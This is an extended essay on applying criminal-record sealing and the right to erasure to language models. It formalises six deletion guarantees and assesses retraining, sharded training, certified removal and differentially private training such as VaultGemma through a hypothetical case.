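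In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the rules on convictions to Google's search results. When someone asks Google to remove links about old criminal proceedings from searches for their name, Google must consider the seriousness of the offence, the outcome of the case, the time that has passed and the person's role in public life, among other things. Even if the links stay, Google must rearrange the results to give an up-to-date picture of the person's legal position, with the current information first. A chatbot that writes a single paragraph about someone has no list to reorder, but it could be required by analogy to mention an acquittal before the arrest. The same approach would harm a person with a sealed conviction, because the most recent information is what they want to keep private.

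In a 2018 English case, two businessmen known as NT1 and NT2, both with spent convictions, asked the High Court to make Google delist reports about them. The judge ordered it for NT2, who had shown remorse, and refused it for NT1, who had not and was still in business. A spent conviction weighed heavily in favour of delisting but did not decide the matter. A developer that followed this standard would need someone to judge each request and could not rely on an automatic list.

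On the same day as *GC and Others*, the EU court ruled in *Google v CNIL* that EU law does not oblige a search engine to delist results worldwide. The search engine must delist them on its versions for EU countries and seriously discourage users there from getting around the restriction. A developer could copy that arrangement with an output filter that depends on the user's location, but not by removing information from the weights, which are the same for every user.

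### Whether the weights contain personal data

The right to erasure may apply to a model's weights if they contain personal data; otherwise it applies only to the model's inputs and outputs. In a July 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data because they break text into fragments and keep only numerical relations between them. On this view, storing a model is not processing of personal data, but people can still exercise their rights against the service that uses it.

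The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position that December. In Opinion 28/2024, it concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it directly, or obtain the data through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators must assess each model individually. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order remedies up to and including erasing the model.

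The board has the better argument. A compressed file also consists of numbers that look nothing like the original text, yet it still contains that text. If a prompt with Reyes's name reliably produced the newspaper's line from the weights alone, the weights would contain her conviction in every sense that matters to her. But the board's test is demanding, because a developer has to consider everyone whose data it used, and one failed attempt at extraction doesn't prove that the next will fail.

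Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?*, conclude that machine unlearning is a "partial remedy" at best for satisfying privacy laws of this kind. Exact removal is resource-intensive, and less demanding methods are often too imprecise for the right to erasure. They recommend the more intensive methods for legally significant requests, where a company may need evidence for an audit, and lighter filters for everyday safety. Like Bogen and colleagues, they warn that a model can still reveal something about the person even after successful removal. Their standard is stricter than Virginia's. A filter that reliably stopped a screening company's model from disclosing Reyes's conviction could satisfy the Virginia code and still fall short of Article 17.

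Sometimes there is no training data to remove. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT about himself. It told him that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crime was invented, but the answer included his real home town and correct details about his children. noyb cited the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped repeating the story, but noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. Removing documents from the training data and retraining would not fix this, because no document had described the murders.

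### What OpenAI offers

People can ask OpenAI to keep their information out of ChatGPT's answers, whether or not they have an account. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* lists criminal convictions among the factors the company weighs. Reviewers may consider how much time has passed, whether the information reflects the outcome of the case and whether the public still has an interest in it. These resemble the considerations in *GC and Others*. "No single factor is decisive", and the company can refuse. It promises only to suppress the information in ChatGPT's responses, not to remove it from the model's weights.

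Reyes could submit a request, but the policy says the right exists under "some privacy laws", and she would struggle to name one that helps her in Virginia. She would have to send proof of identity, links to chats in which ChatGPT mentioned her conviction, and detailed reasons why it should stop. The obvious reason is the sealing order, so she would be telling a private company about a conviction that Virginia lets her deny to employers. OpenAI also treats information from official registers as potentially of public interest, although not indefinitely. The order would probably count in her favour, but OpenAI could weigh it against that interest, whereas a screening company that knew of the order would have no such discretion.

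## The legal duties written as testable guarantees

Clearance statutes often define a duty by comparison with a hypothetical world. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Dissemination and retention of expunged records*, part of the state's juvenile code, officials must treat an expunged offence "as if it never occurred". Cryptographers define security similarly, by asking whether anyone could tell the real system from an ideal one that the secret never entered. The same method can turn each of the six duties into a statement that a test could prove false.

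The comparison has to be between probabilities, because training is partly random and two runs on the same text give different weights. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, use a measure called (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, which is closely related to the one in differential privacy. Let P and Q be two probability distributions over the same possible results, such as weights or answers. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every event E that someone could check for,

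P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ  and  Q(E) ≤ e^ε · P(E) + δ.

Here e is the constant, about 2.718, ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. If both ε and δ are zero, the distributions are identical. If ε is 0.1 and δ is one in a million, an event with a 10 per cent chance under Q has at most about an 11 per cent chance under P. If ε is 3, an event with a 1 per cent chance under Q could have a 20 per cent chance under P, so the guarantee is weak. Below, P ≈ Q means P and Q are indistinguishable for some stated ε and δ.

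### Two definitions of deletion

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) gave the first general definition of deletion in these terms. The parties are a data collector, a person who requests deletion, and the environment, which is everyone else. The definition compares a real world, in which the requester sends the collector some data and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world, in which the requester stays silent. The collector complies if no test of its final memory and everything the environment has seen can tell the two worlds apart with more than a negligible advantage. Cohen and colleagues call this deletion-as-confidentiality.

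This strict standard covers traces as well as content. Many databases mark a deleted entry with a "tombstone", which alone violates the definition because it shows that something used to be there. The Code of Virginia requires a similar marker when a court grants an ordinary petition to seal a conviction. The State Police must note on the person's criminal history that the offence was sealed. The code does not require this note for automatic sealings like Reyes's.

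The definition also forbids the collector from ever showing the data to anyone else, even before the request, because nobody can wipe the environment's memory. This rules out any public record. Garg and colleagues offer two ways to relax the definition. One lets the collector remember that it deleted something, but not what. The other lets the collector pass data on, and requires that no trace remain anywhere in the combined system if the recipients also honour deletion requests. If the collector meets this requirement and a trace still remains, a recipient is at fault. This second version is close to the duty of notice and updating.

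Cohen and colleagues object that deletion-as-confidentiality makes ordinary social services impossible. If Alice posts on a public bulletin board and Bob reads the post, the board can never comply. Their alternative, deletion-as-control, allows any use of the data before deletion. After deletion, the holder's state may depend on Alice's data only through the effects the data has already had on other people.

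To test compliance, the tester first runs the real world and logs every message the environment sends to the holder. A dummy then sends the same messages to a fresh copy of the holder, with Alice absent. Since the holder may use random numbers, a simulator chooses the numbers for the second run. The holder complies if the second run ends in the same state with probability at least 1 − δ, and if the simulator's numbers are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from genuine random ones. In other words, the holder's state must have a plausible explanation that does not involve Alice.

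Suppose the holder starts with a random string of bits, flips some of them with each message, and ignores deletion requests. It complies perfectly, because the final string could equally have come from a different random start without Alice's messages. If Bob had reposted Alice's words under his own name, the replay would include his copy, so the board could keep it.

*Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) goes further in separating deletion from secrecy. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the paper's definition lets a holder keep any information about Alice that other parties have already seen. Cohen and colleagues object that a message board that tracks who has read each post would then never need to delete any post that somebody had read. This objection seems decisive for criminal records, because courts announce convictions in public and a custodian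 could keep nearly everything under this definition.

Sealing satisfies neither of the two main definitions. Suppose a Virginia court seals Reyes's entry by moving it offline. A tester who searches the court's memory for "Reyes, petit larceny" finds it with probability 1 in the real world and 0 in the ideal one, the largest possible gap. Sealing also fails deletion-as-control, since no choice of random numbers would give the court an entry that nobody sent it. Letting the court remember only that it deleted something doesn't help, because the court still has the content. The court is not at fault, since Virginia orders it to keep the file, and Garg and colleagues expressly set aside cases where the law requires a collector to preserve data.

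Both definitions also assume that the person who asks for deletion supplied the data, but police and court staff wrote Reyes's record, and newspapers and mugshot sites passed it to the developer. If all of them count as part of the environment, a developer can ignore Reyes's request and still satisfy deletion-as-control, since the replay would include their messages. The definition protects her only if the "requester" stands for whoever supplied the 12 documents. The framework of Garg and colleagues permits this, because one requester can represent several people or just part of someone's data.

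Sealing resembles half of deletion-as-confidentiality. From the date of the order, it limits what outsiders can see but leaves the holder's memory unchanged. Most of the six guarantees must therefore concern the model's answers and decisions, and only one concerns its weights.

### The six guarantees

Let D be the training text, and let r be the documents in D that state the conviction. In Reyes's case, there are 12 of them. Let A be the training procedure, so A(D) is the model's weights.

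Destruction concerns what the developer still has. Let U be whatever the developer does to the weights after the order. The guarantee is

U(A(D)) ≈ A(D without r).

The altered weights must have nearly the same distribution as the weights of a model trained without the record. Cohen and colleagues show that the usual definitions of machine unlearning all have roughly this form, though many check only the model's output at one moment. A developer could pass such a test while keeping the 12 documents in its archive, then train the next model on them. A full test would compare everything the developer has kept.

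The result also depends on who chooses r. If the developer chose it and missed the blog post about "Dana R.", the proof would cover the destruction of only 11 documents. The guarantee must also name the record holder it applies to. For example, an early definition of juvenile expungement, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 099-0835*, required officials to "physically destroy" records but exempted prosecutors' internal files and databases.

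Non-disclosure concerns what an unauthorised user can get out. Let S be the whole system, including any search tool and filters, and let S₀ be the same system with the record absent from its training text and from anything it retrieves. Over n questions,

Pr[S outputs the record] ≤ Pr[S₀ outputs the record] + p.

The comparison with S₀ accounts for lucky guesses, since petit larceny is a common offence and a model that had never processed Reyes's name might still guess it. The number of questions matters because the risk of disclosure grows with each one. If each answer has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the conviction, a user who asks 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of learning it.

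No clearance statute states a value for p. The Code of Virginia forbids disclosure but exempts some accidental disclosures from penalties. Court clerks are immune from lawsuits over the release of sealed records unless they were grossly negligent or acted wilfully, and state employees who disclose a sealed record commit a crime only if they do so knowingly and intentionally.

The right of denial needs a comparison between two people. Imagine a counterpart to Reyes with the same name, age, town and work history, but no conviction on record. For any series of questions from an unauthorised user,

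answers about Reyes ≈ answers about her counterpart.

This covers everything a user can observe, including refusals, odd wording and delays. The counterpart is hard to specify. Read literally, the Illinois phrase "as if it never occurred" removes the theft and all its consequences, so the charity's newsletter would never have thanked Reyes for court-ordered hours. A narrower reading removes only the record and leaves the newsletter. A tester can apply the narrower reading by taking documents out of a test copy, whereas nobody can reconstruct Reyes's life without the theft. But the narrower reading doesn't protect her if the conviction can be guessed from the documents that remain. The guarantee also can't help with anyone who asked before the order. An employer who learned of the conviction from a chatbot in August and got a blank answer in October can infer that the record was expunged in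 between.

For non-use, let M be a decision procedure, x everything in an application except the conviction, and c the conviction. For every x,

M(x, c) ≈ M(x, no conviction).

If a shop's hiring tool would invite Reyes to an interview with 60 per cent probability, this guarantee requires it to do so with nearly the same probability after someone deletes the larceny from its input or its training data. Virginia law requires only parts of this, and the full guarantee goes beyond the law for most private hiring there. A landlord may not reject an application solely because the applicant declined to disclose a sealed conviction. A lawyer may not use a sealed conviction to discredit a witness unless its value as evidence substantially outweighs the prejudice it would cause and the other side has had written notice.

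Permitted access requires a list, G, of the users and purposes that the law authorises. For any request outside G, the limits on disclosure, denial and use all apply. For a request inside G, the system must return the true record with probability at least 1 − η, where η is the tolerated failure rate. An answer with the wrong date or offence counts as a failure, so what a model learned from a newspaper story is a poor source.

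G must pair users with purposes, because a police officer may look Reyes up when she applies for a job with the force but not to satisfy a neighbour's curiosity. Virginia's 28 purposes also include checks on gun buyers, decisions about who can serve on a jury, and disclosure to the person whose record it is. Reyes is therefore an authorised user of her own record, and the system must distinguish her from anyone else who types her name. Garg and colleagues found that even a simple storage service needs reliable authentication to meet their definition, because without it one user could read another's data and remember it after deletion.

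The notice and updating guarantee sets a deadline for the other five. If a court makes an order at time t, the applicable guarantees must hold from t + Δ onwards for the custodian and every known holder of a copy, where Δ now denotes the longest permitted delay. Virginia sets no single value for Δ, and it requires screening companies to delete "promptly" without specifying a number of days. California's consumer privacy law, however, allows 45 days for deletion requests, extendable to 90, according to Bogen and colleagues. Illinois gives local police 60 days to tell a minor about an expungement, but this notice does not go to holders of copies.

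The deadline affects the choice of method. A developer could save money by collecting a year's orders and retraining once, as Bogen and colleagues suggest for deletion requests, but Reyes's conviction might stay in the weights for most of a year. With a 30-day limit on disclosure, the developer would need to suppress the conviction until the retraining.

### What one guarantee implies about another

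For a model on its own, destruction does limit disclosure. Anything a user gets from the weights alone inherits the bound on the weights, however many questions the user asks. If the model trained without the record would output it with probability b, the altered model does so with probability at most e^ε · b + δ. The excess is therefore at most

p = (e^ε − 1) · b + δ.

If ε is 0.1, b is 1 per cent and δ is one in a million, then p is about a tenth of a percentage point.

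That no longer holds once the model is part of a larger system. A model retrained without the 12 documents satisfies destruction perfectly, with ε and δ both zero, but it can still repeat the newspaper's round-up from a web search. S₀ would have had no round-up to repeat, so the excess is close to 1 and non-disclosure fails almost completely.

Bogen and colleagues give several examples of a different gap, in which a model trained without the record still produces the unwanted output. In one, a developer retrains a model without a person's data. A user then enters the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers their health status from what it learned about similar people. In another, developers trained an image generator, CommonCanvas, only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the training set included people's own photographs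 of the character. An inference about Reyes from the charity's newsletter would be similar. Non-disclosure as written above would permit it, since S₀ makes the same inference. A regulator who wanted to prevent it would have to limit the total probability of disclosure instead of the excess, and removing r could not achieve that.

Suppression does not imply non-use. Suppose a filter keeps every answer from mentioning Reyes's conviction. A hiring tool built on the same weights scores her 61, when it would have scored her 74 without the record, and the shop interviews everyone who scores at least 70 and no one else. Non-disclosure holds with p equal to zero, but Reyes loses an interview she would otherwise have been certain to get. The filter could not catch this because the only output it had to inspect was the number 61. Non-use does not imply non-disclosure either. A landlord who picks tenants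 by lottery satisfies non-use even if his chatbot recites every applicant's convictions.

The right of denial implies non-disclosure, at least when the comparison is with the counterpart. If nobody can distinguish the answers about Reyes from the answers about someone without a record, the answers about Reyes cannot include her conviction noticeably more often. Non-disclosure does not imply the right of denial, because a model can withhold her conviction by refusing to answer, and the refusals can still distinguish her from someone without a record.

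### What a refusal gives away

Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss the criminal history of anyone with a sealed record. It also refuses for 2 per cent of other people, perhaps because the question triggers an unrelated safety rule. If 5 per cent of people have a sealed record, then out of 1,000 people the chatbot refuses for all 50 who have one and for 19 of the other 950. Since 50 of the 69 refusals concern someone with a sealed record, an employer who gets a refusal can put the chance that the person has one at 72 per cent, up from 5 per cent before asking.

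In general, if a share s of people have a sealed record and the system refuses for a share f of the rest, the chance after a refusal is

s / (s + f · (1 − s)).

The result is sensitive to the assumed 5 per cent. At 1 per cent, a refusal would mean a 34 per cent chance that the person has a sealed record. Kutner (2026), in *Virginians with marijuana charges-- and more-- can now get that criminal history*, reports that about 20 per cent of Virginians have a conviction or a past arrest. Not all of those records are sealed, but if they were, a refusal would mean a 93 per cent chance.

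The chatbot's answers also reveal information, because it refuses to answer about anyone with a sealed record. None of the 931 people it answers about has one. An employer could prefer applicants who don't trigger a refusal, without learning what anyone did.

This chatbot satisfies non-disclosure because it never outputs a conviction, but it badly fails the right of denial. A refusal is 50 times as likely for Reyes as for her counterpart, so with δ at zero, ε would have to be at least 3.9. Refusing more often for other people would weaken the signal only slowly. If the chatbot refused for half of them, a refusal would still nearly double the estimate, to 9.5 per cent. Refusals stop revealing information only when the refusal rate is the same for both groups. The simplest way to achieve that is to refuse all questions about the criminal history of private individuals, which would also block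 lawful questions about convictions that have not been sealed.

### The police script and the clerk's script

Virginia's officials face the same problem, and the Code of Virginia prescribes two different answers. The police say that no record exists, as they would for someone who has never been arrested. That answer has the same probability for Reyes as for her counterpart, so both ε and δ are zero, and the property manager can't use it to tell which of the two he is dealing with.

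A court clerk never says that a file is sealed when there was no case, so f is zero and anyone who hears that reply can be certain a sealed record exists. The reply therefore fails the guarantee for every finite ε. Legislators evidently recognised it as a kind of disclosure, because the code separately provides that a clerk who gives it does not break the ban on disclosing sealed records.

Anyone who asks both the sheriff's office and the clerk gets the clerk's answer, so the state as a whole does not satisfy the right of denial even though the sheriff's office does on its own. A test therefore has to cover every source that a user can combine.

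In practice, the clerk's script does less damage than the mathematics implies. Under the code, courts take sealed cases off their public websites, so the property manager would have to contact the right courthouse and ask for the file. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that neither their definition nor earlier ones account for effort. They give the example of Google, which removes a result from searches for a person's name but not from other searches. A chatbot that copied the clerk's script would remove the effort that now protects Reyes, because an employer could use it to check many applications in minutes.

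The police script is the better model for a chatbot, and a developer could follow it in two ways. The first is to add a filter that replaces any mention of a sealed conviction with a statement that no record exists. The filter would need a list of sealed cases, and the developer would be programming the system to state something false. Virginia orders its police to give that answer but does not order developers to do so. The second is to train the chatbot without the record and keep the record out of whatever the system retrieves. The chatbot could then truthfully reply that it has no information about a conviction, as it would for Reyes's counterpart. Removal is more than Virginia's sealing law requires, but it may be the simplest way to protect Reyes's right of denial.

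## Removing the record's influence by retraining or private training

A few methods can prove that particular documents have little or no influence on a model's weights. The simplest is to retrain the model without them. Sharded training and certified removal aim for the same result with less computation, and differentially private training limits in advance how much any document can contribute. Each could in principle meet the destruction guarantee for Reyes's conviction, but those that need less computation than full retraining rely on assumptions that don't hold for large language models.

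### Retraining from scratch

To retrain, the developer deletes the 12 documents from the training text and repeats the whole run from random weights. This meets the destruction guarantee exactly, with ε and δ both zero.

The developer can't simply subtract what the documents contributed. Each adjustment during training starts from the weights that all earlier adjustments produced, so a passage processed on the first day slightly alters the effect of everything after it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that no efficient calculation can trace that influence through a large network and reverse it.

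Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard" of unlearning, as Bogen and colleagues note. But it is expensive and requires the original training text. *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) mentions systems in which the developer cannot access the training data, so nobody can retrain. A company that builds a hiring tool on a model downloaded from someone else is in much the same position. It can delete its own files, but it has no access to the newspaper's round-up in the text used to train the original model.

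### Finding every mention

Retraining removes only the influence of documents someone has found, and a search for Reyes's full name misses the blog post about "Dana R." It also finds too much, including the charity's newsletter, which mentions no offence, and pages about other people called Dana Reyes.

The developer can search broadly for documents to delete, because losing a few hundred pages about people who share Reyes's name will hardly affect a model trained on trillions of words. Missing a document is more harmful, because the new model could learn the conviction from it. In the newspaper's round-up, the developer can cut the line about Reyes and keep the rest, which concerns other defendants.

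### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which makes it possible to retrain only part of a system. The developer splits the training data at random into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between them. The system puts every question to all 20 models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. A document affects only the model trained on its shard, so removing it means retraining only that model.

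The developer also feeds each shard to its model in slices, and saves the weights before adding each new slice. Retraining can then resume from the weights saved just before the document's slice was added. Slicing speeds up the removal of a single document by at most 1.5 times on average, so most of the speedup comes from sharding.

For one document and 20 shards, that saving is a factor of 20. Reyes has 12 documents. If they are spread at random, each shard has a 0.95^12 chance, or about 54 per cent, of containing none of them. The expected number of shards to retrain is

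20 × (1 − 0.95^12) ≈ 9.2.

The developer therefore saves only a little more than half the computation of full retraining. Deleting duplicates before training would help somewhat, because five of the 12 documents are versions of the same newspaper round-up. With only one of those versions left, the eight remaining documents would be spread over 6.7 shards on average.

Putting everything about Reyes into one shard would bring the number down to one. But the developer would have to recognise every mention of her before training, when hers is one of millions of names and no court has sealed anything. The round-up also names other defendants, so their documents would have to go into the same shard, as would those of anyone named alongside them elsewhere. Such groups could soon grow too large to be useful.

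Even with perfect grouping, which confines each person's text to one random shard, Virginia's monthly lists would force the developer to retrain almost every model. If 60 people on a list appear in the training text, the developer can expect to retrain 19 of the 20 models. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the speed-up from sharding disappeared once the number of requests passed three times the number of shards.

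They also suggest putting the data that people are most likely to want removed into a few small shards. In a simulation with three countries whose residents made requests at different rates, this reduced the amount of retraining and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A developer could similarly put all its court reports, jail rosters and mugshot pages into one shard and retrain the model trained on it every month. It would then have to decide whether the shard was worth having. If the shard mainly contributes the names of people charged with minor offences, leaving those names out of the training text would be less work.

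SISA gave its best results on simple tasks. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues removed eight items from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 items from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 categories of photograph, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times as fast. The share of photographs whose correct category was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points, because each model had too little data to learn from.

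That loss is a bad sign for language models, which depend on very large amounts of text. A sharded chatbot would consist of 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, and would have to run all of them to produce each word of an answer. Research on the method has continued, but *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still applies it to convolutional networks, a type of model used mainly for images.

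*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's exactness also requires that deletion requests not depend on the system's earlier outputs. Virginia's automatic sealing orders meet this condition, since they follow from the offence and the date. A letter from Reyes would not meet it if she wrote because a chatbot had told her about her conviction. The paper's remedy is to choose the shards independently of one another, so that one document can fall into several or none. This gives a guarantee for such requests too.

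### Certified removal

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes removing data by altering the existing weights directly. The removal counts as certified if the resulting model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a retrained one, which allows a small difference between the two.

Getting close to the retrained weights is not enough. Suppose only one document in the training text could move a certain weight away from zero. An update that shrinks this weight from 0.5 to 0.001 brings the model very near to a retrained one, but anyone who finds the 0.001 can tell that the document was there. Guo and colleagues therefore hide the leftover error behind random noise, in four steps:

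1. During the original training, the developer adds a random term to the quantity that training minimises, which shifts all the weights slightly and unpredictably.
2. When a request arrives, software calculates how strongly the unwanted example pulled on the weights, and how the error curves around the current weights.
3. From these it takes a single step, called a Newton step, to roughly where the weights would have settled without the example.
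4. It adds an upper bound on the remaining error to a running total. Once the total exceeds what the noise can hide, the developer must retrain from scratch.

Where this method works, it is very fast. For a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, one removal took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for training. A system that recognised types of scene in photographs could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but its accuracy fell from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent.

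Those were linear models, whose error has a single lowest point. Step 3 relies on this because the software has to know where retraining would end up. A language model's error has many low points, and two training runs can settle in different ones. Guo and colleagues say their method does not support such models. Size is also a problem, because the curvature in step 2 is a table with one row and one column for each weight. A model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries. The result is disputed even for linear models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies models with very many weights and rejects the conclusion that one Newton step is enough.

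Guo and colleagues avoid the first problem by leaving unchanged a large network that someone else trained on public data, and removing examples only from a small linear model on top. Bourtoule and colleagues recovered much of their lost accuracy by also starting from a network trained on public data. Both approaches assume that the public data contains nothing that needs to be removed. That assumption fails for a criminal record. The newspaper's round-up and the mugshot pages are public data, so Reyes's conviction would be in the part of the system that neither method changes.

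Newer certified methods cover neural networks more directly. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, review several, including one that clips the weights, adds noise and then trains further on the data to be kept. They warn that accuracy under this method can fall noticeably as models grow. Under their own proposal, the developer trains a model on an anonymised version of the data, saves it, and then trains it further on the original data before deploying it. To meet a deletion request, the developer returns to the saved model and repeats only the second stage, leaving out the records to be deleted.

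In Reyes's case, the first stage might use court reports with the names replaced, so that going back to the saved model would undo everything learned from the named versions. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues tested their method on tables and images, where the location of each piece of information is already known. In web text, software would first have to find the names, and if it failed to anonymise a report about Reyes, the conviction would remain in the saved model.

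Bourtoule and colleagues object to any guarantee with ε above zero because a person who asks for deletion should have no influence left on the model. They are right as a matter of definition. In practice, if ε is 0.1 and δ is tiny, no test of the weights could show with any confidence that the model was ever trained on the documents, and a court would seem to gain little by insisting on zero. The objection is stronger when ε is 2 or more.

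### Limiting influence in advance

Differential privacy applies this kind of bound to the original training. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data, the weights A(D) and A(D′) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. The unit might be a passage, a document or everything about one person, and the guarantee depends heavily on which is chosen.

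Developers usually achieve this with a method called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each passage produces an update to the weights, and a surprising passage produces a large one. DP-SGD first clips the updates, scaling down any that exceed a fixed size, so that the line about Reyes can't move the weights further than any other passage can. It then adds up the clipped updates from a large random batch and adds random noise to obscure each passage's contribution. Finally, accounting software calculates how much all the training steps together could reveal about one unit, and reports the total as ε and δ.

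Weights already meet the destruction guarantee for a document if training without it would have produced nearly the same distribution of weights. Guo and colleagues note that the removal procedure can then leave the weights unchanged. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for deletion-as-control, their definition of deletion. A developer that trains privately and then deletes the training text complies even if it ignores every later deletion request, but not if it keeps the text for its next model.

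Unlike the other methods, private training needs no list of sealed cases, which a developer cannot get in Virginia. It protects everyone in the training text equally, including people whose records a court will seal years later. But it distinguishes facts only by how often they occur, not by their legal status. The model will still learn a politician's conviction that appears in thousands of articles, and it will also learn a notorious case that a court later seals.

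### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained from the start with differential privacy. It has a billion weights, which is small by current standards, but Google's VaultGemma Team (2025) described it in *VaultGemma* as the largest open-weight model of its kind. Google's Amer Sinha still used it as the example of differential privacy at production scale in a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

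VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. This limit is meaningful but loose. Since e² is about 7.4, an output with a 1 per cent chance in a model trained without a given sequence could have a chance of up to about 7.4 per cent in VaultGemma.

Training the model took considerable computing power, with 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences, because noise does less damage when the software spreads it over a large batch. *VaultGemma*, Google Research's announcement of the model, adds that the noise makes training less stable.

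Private training also reduced the model's quality. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11 per cent, while Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, scored 40 per cent. GPT-2, a similar-sized model from 2019, scored 6 per cent. On a set of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 52 per cent, Gemma 3 1B 71 per cent and GPT-2 51 per cent. The VaultGemma Team put the gap between private and non-private models at roughly five years of progress.

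A model trained with differential privacy may make false claims about material it failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing model on Wikipedia articles it had not seen before, with and without differential privacy, and then asked it to write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, 37.7 per cent of the claims were correct without privacy, 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The gap at ε = 16 was not statistically significant on those articles, but in the better articles, human raters found support in the source for 54 per cent of the non-private model's claims and 32 per cent of the private model's. VaultGemma also wrote less accurate articles than the non-private Gemma models.

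A model that has learned only that Reyes was once in court could fill in the rest with false details. An invented burglary would hurt her more than the true petit larceny. Private training limits how much the model can reveal about her documents, but it does not guarantee that the model's output about her is true.

### Twelve documents about one person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, and Reyes's conviction appears in at least 12. The bound for a group follows from applying the definition repeatedly. Removing the first document changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, removing the second changes the result by the same factor again, and so on. Leaving δ aside for the moment, k documents give

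P(E) ≤ e^(kε) · Q(E).

With ε = 2 and k = 12, the total ε is 24, and e^24 is about 26 billion. If a model trained without the documents had a one-in-a-billion chance of completing Reyes's name with "petit larceny", the bound would allow the private model to do so every time. Over the 12 removals, the allowance δ also grows from about one in ten billion to 0.46, which by itself would allow the private model to produce that completion 46% of the time.

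The real count could be higher because the VaultGemma Team sampled some documents up to seven times, though most fewer than three, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. Even if removing duplicates left one version of the round-up and every document were sampled once, eight documents would still give ε = 16 and a factor of about nine million.

These figures are upper limits and do not predict what the model will reveal. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to appear several times in the training data before a privately trained model learned it, and that under stricter privacy settings the model did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies they tried. A private model might therefore never learn Reyes's conviction from 12 mentions, but nobody could prove that from ε = 24.

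Tests of VaultGemma confirm the gap in the guarantee. The VaultGemma Team prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, chose harder cases: passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, a larger non-private model that Google trained with a similar recipe. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 per cent.

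Diwan and colleagues could not inspect VaultGemma's training text, so they don't know how often it contained each passage. Their result is still consistent with Google's and with the guarantee, which is weakest for repeated text, such as a conviction that a newspaper, its copiers and several mugshot sites all published.

A developer could strengthen the guarantee for each document. To give Reyes a total ε of 2, it would need an ε of about 0.17 for each of the 12. Guarantees this strong can greatly reduce accuracy. Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier privately enough to cover ten removals together, and at a total ε of about 0.1 it recognised only 22.7 per cent of house-number digits, not much better than guessing among ten. A system that combined private training with certified removal reached 71.2 per cent.

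The other option is to make the person the unit, so that the software clips everything about Reyes as a single contribution. The software would then have to identify the documents about her, including the one that calls her "Dana R.", which is the search that private training was supposed to avoid.

Differential privacy protects only the data used in the training stage where it is applied. If a screening company takes an ordinary model and trains it privately on its own files, the guarantee covers only those files. The VaultGemma Team warn that the model may already have memorised personal information from its original training text, and that later private training does not erase it.

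### Monthly lists and long training runs

Virginia's court system issues sealing orders every month, but a developer has to settle its training text before a run begins. If a run takes three months, the courts will issue about three more sets of orders before it ends, so the finished model will already be out of date. Training more often would not solve this, because each new model would still be behind by at least the length of its own training run.

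The usual delay would be longer. A developer might start a three-month training run every August and release the new model in November. A court sealed Reyes's conviction in September 2026, a month after the developer had settled that year's training text. The first model without her documents would appear in November 2027, 14 months after the order, and only if someone had told the developer about her by August 2027. Customers who stayed on the old model would still be using one trained on her documents, and a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

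Virginia's rule for screening companies uses the word "promptly", which can hardly mean 14 months, but those companies can comply at once by suppressing the record. The delay matters more where a law forbids keeping the record. If Texas's ban on maintaining expunged records applied to weights, a developer that relied on yearly retraining could be in breach for most of the year.

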